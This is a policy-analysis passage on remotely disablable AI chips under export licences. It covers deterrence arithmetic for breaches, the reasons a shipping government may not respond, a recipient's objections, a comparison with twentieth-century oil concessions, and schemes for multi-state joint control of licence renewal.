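Suppose an operator could make $1.5 billion from a forbidden customer. The operator thinks the shipper has a 50% chance of finding out and a 40% chance of acting if it does. The shipper's response would cost the operator $5 billion.

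0.5 × 0.4 × $5 billion = $1 billion

The threat doesn't deter the breach because the expected loss is smaller than the operator's gain, even though the penalty is more than three times that gain.

To change the result by improving only one of the three numbers, the shipper would need a chance of detection above 75%, a chance of acting above 60%, or a penalty above $7.5 billion. Smaller improvements to all three also work, because the numbers are multiplied together. If each rises by a quarter, the expected loss is $1.95 billion.

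Paying informants can raise the chance of detecting a breach. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that a bill the Senate passed in May 2026 would give whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their information. If the Johor employee's information led to a $100 million fine, the employee could receive $10 million to $30 million. The bill would also require BIS to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report, which might make a response more likely.

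A harsher penalty doesn't necessarily deter more. Suppose an off-switch doubles the operator's loss to $10 billion but harms so many innocent tenants that the shipper is only 20% likely to use it. The expected loss is still $1 billion. Slowing the chips might cost the operator only $4 billion, but if the shipper is 80% likely to do it, the expected loss is $1.6 billion, just enough to deter the breach.

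The formula treats the breach as a commercial decision. A government that wants a military AI model may value it more than any amount of lost business. To deter a breach, the loss also has to fall on whoever decides to commit it. A manager who expects to leave before the penalty arrives may ignore it.

In an agreement between rival states, the main penalty for a breach may be the end of the agreement. Aarne and Petrie model two blocs that have agreed to limit AI development and would return to a dangerous race if either broke the agreement. They find that both blocs would probably keep it if the first to break it had at most a 75% chance of winning the race, the race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning was worth about 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or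 about 1.01 times as much as keeping it. Keeping it becomes the better choice if catastrophe is worse than losing.

### Why a shipper may choose not to act

Responding to a breach can be expensive for the shipper. When the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in spring 2025, the company wrote off $5.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. The US government now has a direct financial interest too. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that President Trump said the government would receive 25% of H200 sales to China. At that rate, ending $1 billion of sales over a breach would cost the government $250 million.

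The responsible agency, BIS, may also be short of staff. OPB's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's H20 chip crackdown* (2025) reports that earlier plans to restrict the H20 had stalled partly for this reason.

Sometimes a government changes its policy. After the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may have bought advanced chips without licences. A source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips moved this way in about a year, though the true number is uncertain (Quartz, 2026). Other recipients can see this lack of enforcement and may conclude that the shipper is unlikely to act against them.

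In the Johor case, the shipper might hesitate for several other reasons. Acting could reveal which employee had talked. The documents might be good enough to worry officials but not to convince a court, or Malaysia's government might be helping with a more important investigation. These can be good reasons to hold back in a particular case, but each time the shipper does so, its next threat becomes less credible.

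A government can make its threats more credible by making it harder to back down. According to The Standard, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, so that future administrations couldn't loosen them as easily. Eastland reported that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to include the Act in the annual defence bill. But the Act wouldn't necessarily make BIS respond to an individual breach.

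### The recipient's case, premise by premise

The owner of the Johor data centre might object that no foreign party should be able to switch off its machines, because it paid for them. This objection is strong if the shipper adds a condition after the sale, as BIS can do by changing its rules. It is weaker if the owner knew about the licence when it ordered the chips, because people often buy things with limits on their use.

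The owner also depends on the machines, as do the banks and hospitals that rent them. The owner may have few alternatives, because Nvidia dominates the market and many engineers have trained on its tools. Yew and colleagues report that Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India as part of its "sovereign AI" programme. This dependence makes a shutdown more harmful, but it isn't evidence that one is likely.

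An owner can object to remote disablement by pointing to the shipper's record. In April 2025 the US administration dropped its plan to restrict sales of the H20 chip, then imposed restrictions within weeks and had lifted them by August. These decisions didn't disable any chips, but an owner could reasonably fear that a government might treat licences the same way in a trade dispute. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement, because many states won't accept one government having that much power over them.

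The owner's last worry is spying. A check on location reveals little, but evidence about workloads could expose a tenant's secrets. American companies sell "sovereign" cloud services that store data in the customer's own region, but Yew and colleagues warn that US authorities may still be able to access it. The risk depends on what the shipper monitors and whose laws apply to the company that holds the records.

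Even if all these premises are true, the owner still has to show that the risk of an unfair shutdown is worse than the harm an unstoppable breach could do. A hospital in Johor and a government that fears a hostile military's AI will probably disagree about which is worse.

### The comparison with foreign oil companies

Yew and colleagues compare the sale of "sovereign AI" with the oil concessions of the twentieth-century Middle East, agreements that gave American and British companies exclusive rights to oil-producing land. In Iran, the company that later became BP used complicated formulas to calculate the government's royalties, which helped turn political disputes about control into technical ones about payments.

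By the 1970s, new contracts gave the oil states more ownership and control on paper. But according to a study that Yew and colleagues quote, a state that couldn't examine a company's operations might have only "token authority" over it. Foreign companies had mostly trained local workers to operate equipment from particular suppliers, while engineering and research stayed abroad. As a result, many states still depended on foreign expertise after nationalising their oil.

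A country that buys AI servers could similarly own the building and the chips but depend on the supplier for software, repairs and the next generation of hardware. An operating licence would increase this dependence. The oil comparison suggests that recipients should bargain for skills as well as machines. After nationalisation, Saudi Arabia's oil company Aramco began scoring its suppliers on local training, research and wages, and a government buying AI systems could do the same.

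The comparison is weaker on ownership. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that oil companies came to obtain something the host country had, whereas AI companies offer to supply something it lacks. A 1962 United Nations resolution declared that peoples have permanent sovereignty over their natural resources. A recipient could apply that principle to its land and energy, and perhaps its data, but not so easily to chips made in Taiwan.

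An oil state that nationalised its wells kept the oil, but a country that seized a data centre would have chips that quickly lost value. Chip recipients therefore have more reason to fear a cut-off than the oil states did, and less power to retaliate.

### The shipper's reply

The shipper can reply that some recipients could not get chips at all without the licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* suggests that manufacturers might be able to sell licensed chips to customers that export rules would otherwise exclude. Those customers would gain, but the reply doesn't apply to a recipient that can already buy ordinary chips and would now get the same chips with an off switch.

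The shipper can also say that ownership has never given people unlimited rights over dangerous goods. Countries that buy American nuclear reactors accept inspections and conditions meant to stop them from using the supplies to make nuclear weapons. This is a good argument for controls on the most dangerous uses of AI, but it doesn't justify a power to stop ordinary uses, such as a bank's fraud detection.

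The shipper would also benefit from limits on its own power. A threat works only if the recipient expects to be safer when it complies. Suppose the operator in the earlier example sees a 10% chance that the shipper will cut it off whether or not it complies. Its risk of losing $5 billion is 10% if it complies and 28% if it doesn't (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). The breach adds only 18 percentage points of risk, so the expected loss that deters the operator falls from $1 billion to $0.9 billion.

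### Rules under joint control

One way to limit both sides is to let several states decide together whether to renew a licence. Petrie and colleagues describe versions in which every state has to sign, a majority has to, or one signature is enough. The choice matters a great deal. Suppose five states share control. Each has a 10% chance of refusing to sign when the recipient has done nothing wrong, and a 70% chance of refusing after a real breach. If they decide independently, the results are:

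| Signatures needed to renew | Chance of an unfair shutdown | Chance of a shutdown after a real breach |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 41% | 99.8% |
| Any three | 0.9% | 84% |
| Any one | 0.001% | 17% |

Requiring three signatures protects the recipient almost as well as requiring one and still makes a response to a breach likely. But real governments wouldn't decide independently. If three of the five governments were close allies of the shipper, they might all refuse to sign, and the recipient would be little safer than before.

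Rules that apply to everyone's chips raise a similar problem. Aarne and Petrie propose requiring every major state or bloc to approve a new rule, but letting a smaller number extend the current one. No single state could then impose a rule to suit itself or shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign an update. But the state least concerned about a risk could block any new rule to deal with it.

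A recipient could also keep a guaranteed minimum of computing use. Petrie and colleagues suggest building a "bill of rights" into the chip that would always allow small groups of chips and approved models to run, even without a licence. A hospital could then keep using AI to read scans during a dispute. But any mistake in these permanent permissions would be hard to correct, because nobody could force owners to install the fix.

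All these protections depend on hardware that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. This might raise the security equipment's share of the total cost from about 5% to 10%. Inspectors could also take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If a manufacturer had secretly altered 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of taking apart at least one of them.

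Joint control is further from use than the licences themselves. According to Ansari, researchers have proposed requiring several jurisdictions to agree before anyone can disable a chip, but nobody has designed such a system in detail. A state that can make its own advanced chips could also leave the agreement gradually by building them without the controls, and then sell them to recipients that never wanted a licence.
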